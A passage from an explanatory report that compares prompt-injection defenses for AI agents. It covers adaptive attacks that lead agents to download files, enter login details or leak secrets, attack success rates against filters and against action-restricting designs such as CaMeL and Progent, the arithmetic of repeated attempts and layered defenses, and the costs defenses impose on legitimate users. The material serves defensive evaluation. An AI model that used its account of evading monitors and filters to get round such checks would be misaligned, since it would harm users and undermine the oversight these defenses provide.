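Hofer and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with no added defense. Their best automated attacks succeeded in about 5% of attempts, and in about 30% of cases within four attempts. Injections tuned on small open models didn't work on GPT-5, so an attacker would have to tune them on GPT-5 itself. That is a real obstacle if a company runs a private model, but a small one if anyone can subscribe to the product.

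The highest recent attack success rates come from agents that browse the web by looking at screenshots. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaptiveVPI, a test in which the attacker controls a pop-up on a page the agent visits. The attacker has a description of the defense and up to ten tries per page. Averaged over the defenses, the attack got the agent to download a file, enter login details or grant a permission in about 92% of runs.

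Most of these defenses barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed pop-ups on these pages, so adaptation can't explain why they failed. With no defense, fixed pop-ups succeeded in 89.3% of runs for agents that received a list of the page's buttons and links along with the screenshot, and in 92.0% for agents that saw only the screenshot. The best evidence that adapting matters is the result for SnapGuard, a detector that held the fixed attack to 15.9% and 24.3% for the two types of agent. Adaptive attacks raised those rates to 80.6% and 78.3%. Zhang and colleagues developed all the attacks on one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which was vulnerable to nearly all of them, so a stronger agent might do considerably better.

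Ma and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages. The attack success rate fell to 0%, but the detector began to flag many harmless pop-ups. They measured the 0% on fixed pages, without letting the attacker adapt again. They point out that an attacker can always rerun the search against the retrained detector, and they doubt that any defense based on recognising malicious content can stop an attacker who keeps doing so.

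### Whether action-restricting defenses hold up better

If a defense enforces rules outside the model, the attacker's text has to look harmless and also produce a harmful action that the rules allow. CaMeL and Progent are the two best-studied defenses of this kind.

CaMeL splits the work between two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and extracts the values the program needs, but it can't call any tools. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and who may see it, and checks this against a policy before each tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary sandbox, which might allow all outgoing email and so let an injection send private data in a plausible message.

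Suppose the user says "pay the attached bill". The privileged model writes a program that reads the attachment, gets the amount and the payee, and makes the payment. If the attachment also contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents, the program won't forward them, because it has no such step and the model that wrote it never received the attachment. The attacker can still change the payee's account number. The quarantined model will copy the false number, but CaMeL records that it came from an attachment, and a suitable policy will block the payment or ask the user to confirm it.

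CaMeL therefore guarantees that injected text can't add steps to the plan or supply a value where the policy requires a trusted source. This guarantee depends on the policy being right. According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary, no injection covered by the guarantee succeeded when CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their study because the attack was bound to fail in most of their cases. They added that these designs suit only a limited range of tasks.

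Progent checks an agent's tool calls without changing the agent itself. The checks run in ordinary code, but a language model writes the policy and can revise it as the agent reads new material, so an attacker might be able to persuade that model to allow something it shouldn't. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's developers reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. When they attacked the policy-writing model, attack success stayed between about 0.5% and 4.2%.

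Ma and colleagues tested both systems with AutoDojo. The table gives attack success rates under adaptive attack, with PIGuard for comparison.

| Model | No defense | PIGuard | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 28.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 34.7% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 10.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 5.1% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
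| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

CaMeL and Progent have lower attack success rates than PIGuard on every model. More importantly, adapting helped the attacker very little. Compared with the fixed attack, AutoDojo raised the success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points against CaMeL and 2.1 against Progent. DRIFT, another action-restricting defense, was more vulnerable to adaptation. It uses a language model during the task to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's request, and AutoDojo more than doubled the attack success rate against it on GPT-4o-mini (2.6% to 6.4%) and Gemini-2.5-Flash (3.9% to 9.0%). This suggests that action-restricting defenses are weakest where they still rely on a model's judgement.

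These results warrant caution. CaMeL prevented the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks, and an agent that can do less will also carry out fewer of an attacker's instructions. On AgentDyn's everyday errands, AutoDojo still succeeded 28.5% of the time against GPT-4o-mini with Progent, compared with 90.5% without Progent. Some of the researchers also designed ROPE, a defense that tracks the origin of values much as CaMeL does, so they have some stake in this approach.

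In Narisetty and colleagues' independent test of Progent, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time on average with no defense and 4.2% with Progent. The researchers then wrote an adaptive attack against the model that writes Progent's policies, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time on average. Excluding the office tasks, where no attack worked, the averages are about 39% with no defense, 6% with Progent and 4% for the adaptive attack.

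The adaptive attack did worse than the ordinary one. Narisetty and colleagues think the wording meant to reassure the policy-writing model also made the injection less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. If so, the low success rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defense. They used one small model, eight user tasks per group and a single attack template, which they wrote by hand and didn't improve through search. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this kind of defense. They state these limits and describe the result as preliminary.

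None of these tests subjected CaMeL or Progent to the hundreds of queries per case and hundreds of human attackers that the 12 earlier defenses faced. The case for defenses that restrict actions rests partly on measurements and partly on an argument about how they work. The argument is strongest for CaMeL, because its privileged model never reads the attacker's text. It is weaker for Progent, whose policy can change in response to that text.

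### An output filter that never leaked

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) report a sharper contrast in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, such as an access code, in a model's developer instructions and had an attacking model try to extract them through the chat window. The attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and learned from the replies.

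Every defense that relied on the model to protect secrets eventually failed. Telling the model never to reveal credentials worked until round 49, and repeating the security rules at the end of the prompt worked until round 277. A filter on incoming messages failed at round 39. The only configurations that survived had an output filter, which was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the developer's instructions. The researchers report no leaks from these configurations in 15,000 attacks.

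The result of zero leaks is much less impressive than it looks, because the researchers checked for leaks by searching the reply for the secret's exact text, which is essentially what the filter does. If the model had revealed the code in a foreign alphabet or spelled it out with spaces, both the filter and the scoring would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their result shows that an attacker can't stop a text search from blocking an exact match, but it doesn't show that the model never revealed the secrets in another form.

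The claim that only output filtering held also depends on what counts as a leak. With the output filter removed and all the other defenses combined, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored high enough to include even one of the secrets. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product. The study concerns users who attack a chatbot directly. A team can't apply the result to indirect injection, because an agent that reads a stranger's email could do harm without revealing any fixed string.

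### What enforced rules leave open

Rules that restrict an agent's actions can't prevent it from giving the user a false summary, and CaMeL's stated goals exclude preventing harm done through text alone. If an injected email makes the assistant report that a supplier has changed its bank details, the user may send the payment to the attacker's account herself. As people come to rely on agents' summaries, attackers will have more to gain from falsifying them.

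Rules based on the source of a value also need correct labels, and Narisetty and colleagues think many real deployments will fail at labelling. An email from a colleague may contain a forwarded message from a stranger, and the system has to decide which parts to trust. Designs also differ in how they handle missing labels. FIDES, for example, treats unlabelled content as trusted, so a developer who forgets a label can let an attack through even if it isn't cleverly worded.

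The hardest cases are tasks in which outside content is supposed to decide what happens. A user might ask the assistant to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to her calendar. A strict rule against letting a stranger's text cause an action would forbid this, while a looser rule would let strangers put things in her calendar. The usual compromise is to ask the user for approval, but people who get many requests start approving them without reading them. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem for these defenses, since nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks can be made safe.

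Information can also escape indirectly, and CaMeL's developers showed two ways this can happen in their own system. In one, the attacker makes the program stop with an error under certain conditions, so whether it stops reveals something about private data. The policy doesn't block this because no labelled value reaches the attacker. These leaks seem harder to exploit than getting a document forwarded, but they mean that even CaMeL's protection is partial.

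### Ordinary attackers

Few scammers are likely to run an 800-query search against one person's email assistant, so a team might reasonably ask whether the results of such a search matter. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), who ran this kind of test in *AutoPI*, share the concern. They write that their attacker knows the user's task and gets many attempts, whereas a real attacker rarely knows the system and risks being caught with each failure. They caution that their numbers favour the attacker and are not estimates of real-world risk.

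Nasr and colleagues also concede that filters "can still provide practical value by blocking some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". In their tests, PIGuard lowered the success rate of the fixed attack on Gemini-2.5 Pro from 30% to 0%. A team that expects mostly copied attacks could gain a lot from PIGuard, even though attacks found by search succeeded 71% of the time.

Some filters, though, offered little protection even against an attacker who didn't adapt. On the same model, PromptGuard lowered the fixed attack's success rate only to 26% and Model Armor only to 28%. A filter also adds less on newer models, since AgentDojo's fixed attack hardly ever works on GPT-5 Mini or Claude-Haiku-4.5 even with no defense. Other simple attacks may work better, but a team using a recent model should check how many of them succeed before adopting a filter to stop them.

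Adapting an attack also takes less effort than the phrase "worst case" implies. AutoDojo's attacker needed six rounds and access to a commercial language model, but no knowledge of the defense. Attackers who can subscribe to the same product have less reason to worry about being caught, because they can practise on their own accounts. Hofer and colleagues found that injections tuned on one set of tasks also worked on other tasks, so one attacker could reuse them against many users of the same agent.

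The static and adaptive rates are therefore best read as estimates for different attackers. If an assistant can only draft replies and has access to nothing valuable, most of its attackers will probably reuse old attacks, and the static rate is a fair starting point. If it can make payments, somebody has a reason to spend an afternoon adapting an attack to the defense, and the team should plan around the adaptive rate.

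## How does partial protection add up over many attempts and several layers?

The filter's 6% is the success rate for a single attack email, but an attacker who fails once can usually try again. If the attacker sends ten such emails, the chance that at least one works is much higher. Adding a second filter behind the first may lower the rate a lot or hardly at all.

### The repeated-attempt formula

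Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The attacker needs only one success, so the probability of success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With the filter, each email has a 6% chance of succeeding, so the attacker has a 46% chance of at least one success in ten emails and a 95% chance in fifty. Without the filter, each email has a 30% chance, and ten emails give the attacker a 97% chance. The attacker reaches even odds after two emails without the filter and after twelve with it, so the filter makes a persistent attacker send about six times as many.

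The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of how earlier attempts turned out. We can check the formula against published results from the security firm Gray Swan, which tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in November 2025. The figures in the reported column come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

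| Attempts | Reported success | Formula, with p = 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The formula is roughly right for ten attempts and badly wrong for a hundred.

Differences between scenarios could account for nearly all of the gap. Suppose attacks never work in 37% of the test scenarios and succeed 7.5% of the time in the other 63%. The average success rate for one attempt is 4.7%. At least one attempt succeeds in 34% of scenarios after ten tries and in 63% after a hundred, very close to what Gray Swan found. When scenarios differ in difficulty, putting the average rate into the formula overestimates the chance of a success, because extra attempts add nothing in scenarios where no attack works.

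Those two groups are invented, and other mixtures fit equally well. For example, attacks might succeed 7.8% of the time in 60% of scenarios, 0.2% of the time in another 16%, and never in the rest. The results for one, ten and a hundred attempts would be almost the same, but a thousand attempts would break 74% of scenarios instead of 63%. A team therefore can't safely extrapolate beyond the number of attempts tested. It also can't treat 63% as the risk to its own agent, because that agent could be in the group that never fails or the group that almost certainly fails within a hundred attempts.

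The gap widens when attempts resemble each other. If a model has learned to resist one kind of trick, the tenth version of that trick will probably fail like the first. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that pooling the attacks of three leading models yielded up to 2.4 times as many distinct successes as the best single attacker achieved. This only hints at the effect, because pooling also triples the number of attempts, but the three attackers clearly weren't all finding the same successful attacks.

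Some of Anthropic's tests show the clustering. In July 2026, Anthropic reported the results of 200 attacks on Opus 5 in each of 40 coding scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 attacks succeeded, or 0.56%. If every scenario had been equally hard to attack, the formula would predict at least one success in 27 of the 40, but only 13 had one.

Clustering can be even stronger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in this setting succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases, whereas the formula gives almost 100%. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded against the same model, even without safeguards.

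### Rates in recent system cards

Anthropic's system cards, which describe its tests of new models, give results by number of attempts for two Gray Swan tests. The Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark replaced the older test, Agent Red Teaming (ART), in summer 2026 and builds on a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Both tests draw on attacks that people wrote for such competitions.

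In the table, the ART figures for the three later models come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The IPI figures come from Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 and its September card for Fable 5.1. All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol are versions of Claude.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Many attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | ART | 4.7% | 63.0% in 100 | 99.2% |
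| Opus 4.8 | ART | 0.1% | 9.6% in 100 | 9.5% |
| Mythos Preview | ART | 0.1% | 6.1% in 100 | 9.5% |
| Mythos 5 | ART | 0.1% | 4.8% in 100 | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | IPI, July | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 37.6% |
| Opus 5 | IPI, July | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% |
| Opus 5 | IPI, September | 0.4% | 4.8% in 15 | 5.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | IPI, September | 0.1% | 1.0% in 15 | 1.5% |

For a resistant model, the failure rate over many attempts is more informative than the rate for a single attempt. Three models have the same single-attempt failure rate of 0.1%, yet Opus 4.8 is twice as likely as Mythos 5 to fail within a hundred attempts. Rounding can hide a difference of that size. A reported 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, and by the formula, those rates give about a 5% and a 14% chance of failure over a hundred attempts.

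Opus 5's measured vulnerability more than doubled between July and September, but the test also changed. Gray Swan added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks, and ran the September test with classifiers that sometimes hand a request to an older Claude model. Rates from the two months therefore can't be compared directly, and neither can ART and IPI rates. Even the ART rows may not be comparable with one another, because Anthropic used to include attacks by malicious users on that benchmark and later dropped them.

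Comparisons between developers may be uneven because Gray Swan tested Claude without defenses specific to prompt injection, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had such defenses. Any such defenses would tend to make Claude's lead look smaller than it is. In September, the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and most of the others failed between 24% and 53% of the time.

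An average over settings can also mislead. Fable 5.1's 1.0% combines 4.1% for agents that operate a screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. For a team building an agent that clicks through websites, 4.1% is the better starting estimate.

Attack success rates vary most with the attacker. The competition attacks are a fixed set, chosen because they worked on several models. Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker, Shade, on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models. In September, a stronger version of Shade succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 in coding tasks, although the attack success rate against Opus 5 on the IPI benchmark was 0.4% for a single attempt. Anthropic considers this version of Shade unrealistically well prepared and uses it as a stress test. OpenAI reports that its latest models score near the maximum on common robustness tests, but that its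 earlier models remain highly vulnerable to an attacking model it trained.

OpenAI's published scores are harder to use for estimating the risk from a persistent attacker. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 in OpenAI's test of connectors and 0.910 in its test of function calls. The 9% failure rate on function calls is about three times the model's one-attempt rate on Gray Swan's July test, another sign that rates from different tests aren't interchangeable. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that score in October. If the remaining 2.87% is the one-attempt failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in 15 attempts could be anywhere from 2.87%, if the same few scenarios always fail, to 35%, if the attempts are independent.

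Google's disclosures have been less useful to buyers. VentureBeat found that the Gemini 3 card described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute success rates. For Gemini 4, the security firm PromptArmor advertises its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on the Carbon version. PromptArmor is promoting its own test, but if the claim is right, a buyer who relied on other benchmarks would see only attack success rates of zero and couldn't tell how the risk grows as an attacker keeps trying.

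### What feedback adds

The formula can also give too low an answer, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt. Jain and colleagues let an attacking model read the defender's replies and change its approach over 15 rounds, while the defender kept no memory between rounds. Across 21 scenarios, attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 8.3–19.0% of the time when all 15 rounds were counted.

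Repetition alone, without feedback, could produce much of the increase. Fifteen independent attempts at 1% each give a 14% chance of at least one success. A constant success rate between 0.6% and 1.4% per round would reproduce the full range of results without any learning. Isolating the effect of feedback would require comparing these attackers with others that made 15 attempts without seeing the replies.

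Feedback probably matters more than this experiment can show. Nasr and colleagues used searches that depended on scoring each attempt, and these raised attack success rates from near zero to well over half. A team can check what its own system reveals to outsiders. An assistant that automatically replies to a stranger gives an attacker a result to learn from, while one that leaves a draft for its owner doesn't.

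### When a lower rate deters attackers

A lower success rate deters an attacker if it makes the next attempt cost more than it earns on average. Suppose a successful theft is worth $1,000 and each attempt costs $100, perhaps because the attacker has to set up a convincing fake supplier. If a defense cuts the success rate from 30% to 6%, the average return on an attempt falls from $300 to $60, and the attempt is no longer worth making.

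Most attack emails cost almost nothing to send, so the filter won't discourage their senders, but it can still reduce the harm. As Anthropic points out in the September card, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. If attacks on the assistants reading those inboxes succeed at the average rates from the invented test, the filter cuts the expected number of victims from 300 to 60. The one-attempt rate is the right figure for a mass attack, while the rate within k attempts matters to someone an attacker has singled out.

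Persistence also becomes less attractive if failed attempts expose the attacker. Let q be the chance that a failed attempt ends the attack, for instance because someone notices it and blocks the sender. Each attempt can then end the contest in two ways: the attacker succeeds, with probability p, or fails and gets shut out, with probability (1 − p)q. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of eventually succeeding is therefore

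p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The table applies this to the email assistant, assuming that the attacker never gives up voluntarily and that p stays the same.

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Eventual success, no filter | Eventual success, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 81% | 39% |
| 50% | 46% | 11% |
| 100% | 30% | 6% |

If failed attempts have no consequences, the filter only delays a determined attacker. If half of them end the attack, the filter cuts the attacker's chance of success by about three quarters. When a filter silently deletes suspicious emails, failed attempts don't end the attack, so the same filter may be worth much more if it alerts someone who can act.

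Anthropic, like Damianakis and Psounis, argues that repeated attempts raise a real attacker's risk of detection. But that risk is close to zero for an attacker who practises on their own account, and blocking a sender does little if they can get a new email address for free.

### How two layers combine

Defense in depth is the use of several defenses so that one can stop what another misses. Suppose an attack has to get past two layers, with miss rates p1 and p2. If their misses are independent, the joint miss rate is p1 × p2. In general it is

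P(both miss) = p1·p2 + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two layers tend to miss the same attacks. It equals the correlation between their misses multiplied by √(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2)). For two layers that each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09, and the joint miss rate depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between misses | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
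| 1 | 10% |

At a correlation of 1, the layers always fail together and the second adds nothing. The covariance can also be negative, meaning each layer is especially good at catching what the other misses. In the best case, the two layers that each miss 10% of attacks never miss the same one, so the joint miss rate is zero.

The email assistant already has two layers, the filter and the model itself, because the model can ignore an injection that the filter passes. In the invented test, the model obeyed 30% of attack emails without the filter, and also 30 of the 100 that the filter let through. The two layers therefore missed independently, and multiplying the filter's 20% miss rate by the model's 30% gives the 6% success rate. If every email that got past the filter had also fooled the model, the success rate would have been 20%.

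The theory comes from research on software reliability, where engineers hoped that several teams could write the same program separately and let the versions vote, so that one version's bug would rarely matter. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed why separate work doesn't guarantee independent failures. Some inputs are harder than others, and every team is more likely to get those wrong. If θ(x) is the chance that a newly written version fails on input x, and p is its average over all inputs, two versions fail together with probability p² plus the variance of θ. Since a variance can't be negative, they fail together at least as often as independent versions would, and more often whenever inputs differ in difficulty.

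Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods. A case that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so the model's variance term becomes a covariance, which can be negative. In principle, varied methods can therefore fail together less often than independent ones would.

The same mathematics explained the Opus 4.5 results, where uneven difficulty between scenarios helped the defender by making repeated attempts less productive than the simple formula predicts. Here it hurts the defender, because uneven difficulty between attacks makes stacked layers less protective than the simple product predicts.

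### The dispute over stacking

Supporters of defense in depth argue for layers that work in different ways. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, proposes detectors based on techniques from fields such as forensic linguistics and bioinformatics, on the theory that an attacker would have to evade several unrelated signals at once. In one experiment, all 20 test inputs designed to exploit a known blind spot in a writing-style detector got past it. The full set of detectors caught all 20, and caught 14 without a trained classifier.

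The experiment shows that when an attacker has defeated one layer, other layers can still catch the attack. It doesn't test an attacker who adapts to all the layers, and Munirathinam, who develops the tool, claims only "partial empirical support" for combining detectors. In a separate test, one of the other detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks before the attacker adapted to it and none afterwards.

Anthropic's auto mode feature uses probes to inspect incoming material for injected instructions and a classifier to block dangerous tool calls. The July card describes these layers as ones that "fail independently" because they act at different points. An attack must get past both, as with any two layers in series, but that doesn't make their misses statistically independent. An injection that presents a harmful action as a normal part of the user's job might get past both.

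In Anthropic's September browser test, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 alone and none succeeded with auto mode on. This is good evidence that the model and auto mode together work well against attacks of that kind, although zero successes in a test doesn't mean the true rate is zero. The testers had developed the attacks against an older model and then applied them to the newer ones, so the result doesn't show how well the combination would resist attacks designed to beat it.

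Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues got past defenses based on prompt wording, training, filters and hidden-signal checks. This gives some reason to doubt layered defenses, because an attacker could run the same kind of search against a whole stack.

A low joint miss rate is an average over a particular set of attacks, so an attacker may still find one that passes every layer. If two independent layers each miss 10% of that set, one attack in a hundred passes both. An attacker who can test attacks needs about a hundred tries to find one that works, and can then reuse it. Low correlation between the layers' misses means fewer attacks pass both and finding one takes longer, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from finding one.

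Supporters can reply that text written to pass one layer may do worse against the other. When Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo's attacker more information about PIGuard, its text became better at passing the filter but worse at persuading the agent. This kind of conflict is the best reason to expect a negative covariance. Jain and colleagues also found that different models had different weaknesses. In one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and Gemini. A check by a different company's model might therefore catch some of what the first one misses, though the researchers tested the models separately, not as layers.

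The evidence favours varied layers, provided they differ in what an attacker has to control. Two classifiers with different designs still both read the attacker's text, so an attacker can search for wording that gets past both. A filter and an address-book rule are a better pair, because wording that gets an email past the filter won't add the attacker's address to the user's contacts. The remaining risk is an attack whose action the rule allows, such as the resignation letter.

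Layers can also weaken each other. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that detects possible cybersecurity misuse and redirects suspicious requests to the older Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger version of Shade, attacks succeeded 56.87% of the time, and every success came through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The redirected requests may have contained the stronger attacks, so the two models' results aren't directly comparable. Still, the safeguard against cybersecurity misuse seems to have increased exposure to prompt injection, an effect that can't be found by multiplying the layers' miss rates.

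### Judging a new layer

The joint miss rate has a second form that is more useful for a decision:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The second factor, the new layer's miss rate on attacks that get past the existing layer, is the one to measure. It is 55% for two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. A vendor could truthfully say that the new layer stops 90% of attacks, even though it stops only 45% of those that the existing layer misses.

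Anthropic's results show how much this factor can vary. The last column of the table shows the reduction in successful attacks when the company's safeguards are on. These reductions are approximate because the figures with and without safeguards come from separate runs.

| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Successes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, June | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 98% |
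| Browser, June | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 78% |
| Coding, September | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% |
| Coding, September | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% |

A team can't assume that a safeguard will protect one model as well as it protects another. In the browser test, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 were about equally vulnerable without safeguards, but with them on, attacks succeeded 13 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8. In the coding test, the probes stopped four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but only a fifth of those against Sonnet 5. The probes may have helped Sonnet 5 less because the attacks that beat it are subtler and so harder for the probes to detect too, which would be Eckhardt and Lee's effect.

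The probes protected well against a single attempt. But when the attacker had 200 attempts at each of the 40 coding scenarios, it succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in every scenario, even with the probes on. The probes therefore hardly protected against an attacker who could keep trying unnoticed.

For the email assistant, 30 of the 500 test emails still succeed with the filter on. Suppose the team is choosing between a second filter that catches 90% of all 500 and an address-book rule that blocks only 60% of them. Of the 30 that still succeed, the second filter catches 6, because it resembles the first, and the rule blocks 24. The second filter would lower the attack success rate to 4.8% and the rule would lower it to 1.2%, so the rule is the better addition even though it blocks fewer of the 500 emails on its own.

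The thirty emails that got past the current system are a small sample, and they were written before the new layer existed. The team should collect more attacks that beat the current system, then have the testers adapt them to the current system and the new layer together. If the rule's advantage disappears once testers target recipients already in the address book, the 1.2% applies only to attackers who don't try this.

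## What does the defense cost legitimate users?

The address-book rule that blocked most of the remaining attacks would also stop the assistant from writing to a new client, and the attack success rate doesn't count that. A team has four separate costs to consider:

- **Failed tasks.** The agent no longer finishes work it could do before, which shows up as lower clean utility.
- **Blocked content.** The defense removes or holds back harmless emails, pages or actions, which shows up in the false alarm rate.
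- **Delay and computing.** Each task takes longer and uses more model calls or tokens.
- **Staff time.** Someone has to review alarms, write rules and keep them up to date.

False alarms and failed tasks can increase independently. A filter that blocks a newsletter raises a false alarm, but no task fails if the user didn't ask about the newsletter. A rule that only allows email to addresses in the user's address book can make a task fail even though it flags no content.

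### Tasks that fail

Ma and colleagues measured clean utility on 57 AgentDojo tasks in banking, office chat and travel booking. ProtectAI is a filter, like PIGuard, and the other three defenses restrict actions.

| Model | No defense | PIGuard | ProtectAI | DRIFT | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 43.9% | 47.4% | 49.1% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 47.4% | 50.9% | 50.9% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
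| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% | 33.3% | 35.1% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 45.6% | 47.4% | 59.6% | 78.9% | 38.6% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 70.2% | 47.4% | 50.9% | 45.6% | 63.2% | 40.4% |

The two filters reduced the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. DRIFT lowered the completion rate by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude-Haiku-4.5, but did not lower it on Gemini-2.5-Flash. Progent usually lowered it least, by up to 7 points on four models and 11 on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. CaMeL generally gave the best protection but lowered the completion rate most on every model except GPT-5.4-mini. One task is worth 1.75 points, so a difference of three or four points is only two tasks and could easily be chance.

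These averages combine very different results across applications. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard did not reduce the share of legitimate banking tasks completed, but it cut completed travel bookings from 65% to 25%. It stopped most adaptive attacks in travel booking and few in banking. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, PIGuard cut completed bookings from 80% to 5%, yet adaptive attacks on travel tasks succeeded about 12% of the time with or without it.

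Most defenses reduce task completion much more on AgentDyn, whose 60 tasks involve code repositories, shopping and everyday errands. GPT-4o-mini completed 28 of them with no defense, 15 with PIGuard, 4 with Progent and 1 with ProtectAI. According to *PISmith* (Yin, Geng et al., 2026), these tasks take many steps, and the agent meets helpful instructions as well as malicious ones. A filter may delete the helpful instructions, and a policy derived from the user's request may forbid the steps they call for. On the everyday errands, Progent cut task completion from 40% to 5%, a fall of seven eighths, but cut the success rate of adaptive attacks by only about two thirds.

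Ma and colleagues report that CaMeL did even worse: AgentDyn's developers found that it completed no tasks on any model they tried, so unsurprisingly no attacks succeeded either. *AgentDyn* (2026) states that its main aim is to test whether defenses are practical to deploy, and that its attacks are fairly weak against the newest models. Its results are therefore more useful for judging how much a defense hinders legitimate users than how well it stops attacks.

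Narisetty and colleagues found a larger loss from Progent than Ma and colleagues did on AgentDojo. Utility under attack, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when an injection is present, fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. Banking stayed at 31.9%, but office chat fell from 47.5% to 20.8%, and office tasks such as searching a calendar fell from 56.3% to 28.5%. No attack on those office tasks had worked even without Progent, so the defense halved the share completed without preventing any successful attacks. The small model Qwen2.5-7B wrote Progent's policies in this test, whereas GPT-4o wrote them for Ma and colleagues, which may explain much of the difference. If so, a team that uses a cheaper model to write policies may find that its agent completes fewer tasks.

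Utility under attack can also make a defense look better than it will be in daily use. DataFilter is a model that removes injected instructions from what the agent reads. On GPT-4o-mini, it lowered clean utility from 66.7% to 64.9% but raised utility under the fixed attack from 42.4% to 53.2%, because injections distract an agent from the user's request. At those rates, an agent would complete more tasks with DataFilter than without it only if more than about 14% of its tasks contained an attack. Few agents are likely to meet attacks that often, so clean utility is the better measure of how the defense affects everyday use.

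### False alarms on harmless content

Even a low false alarm rate can cause many failed tasks, because an agent may read a lot of text in a single task. Ma and colleagues, for example, had PIGuard score every sentence and remove those it flagged. If a filter wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless sentences, independently of one another, a task that involves reading 100 of them has a 33% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.996^100). The task may still succeed, but it can fail if the missing sentence contained something the agent needed, such as a price.

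How much a defense harms legitimate use also depends on the kind of text. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested PIGuard on question answering, summarising and code completion, where it lowered the average score only from 74% to 72%. Another detector, DataSentinel, barely lowered scores on most sets of short documents, but it lowered the score from 100% to 8% on a task that involved finding a passage in a long document. A team whose agent reads long contracts would therefore learn very little from a false alarm rate measured on short paragraphs.

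Zhang and colleagues showed how a developer can gain security by accepting false alarms. They retrained a detector, WARD-2B, on the malicious pop-ups from their own test, then ran it on the same pages with an ordinary notice and a harmless button in each pop-up.

| False alarm rate | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless pop-ups, agent sees only a screenshot | 1.1% | 38.9% |
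| Harmless pop-ups, agent also gets a list of buttons and links | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| Harmless pop-ups from another test, screenshot only | 0.0% | 45.6% |
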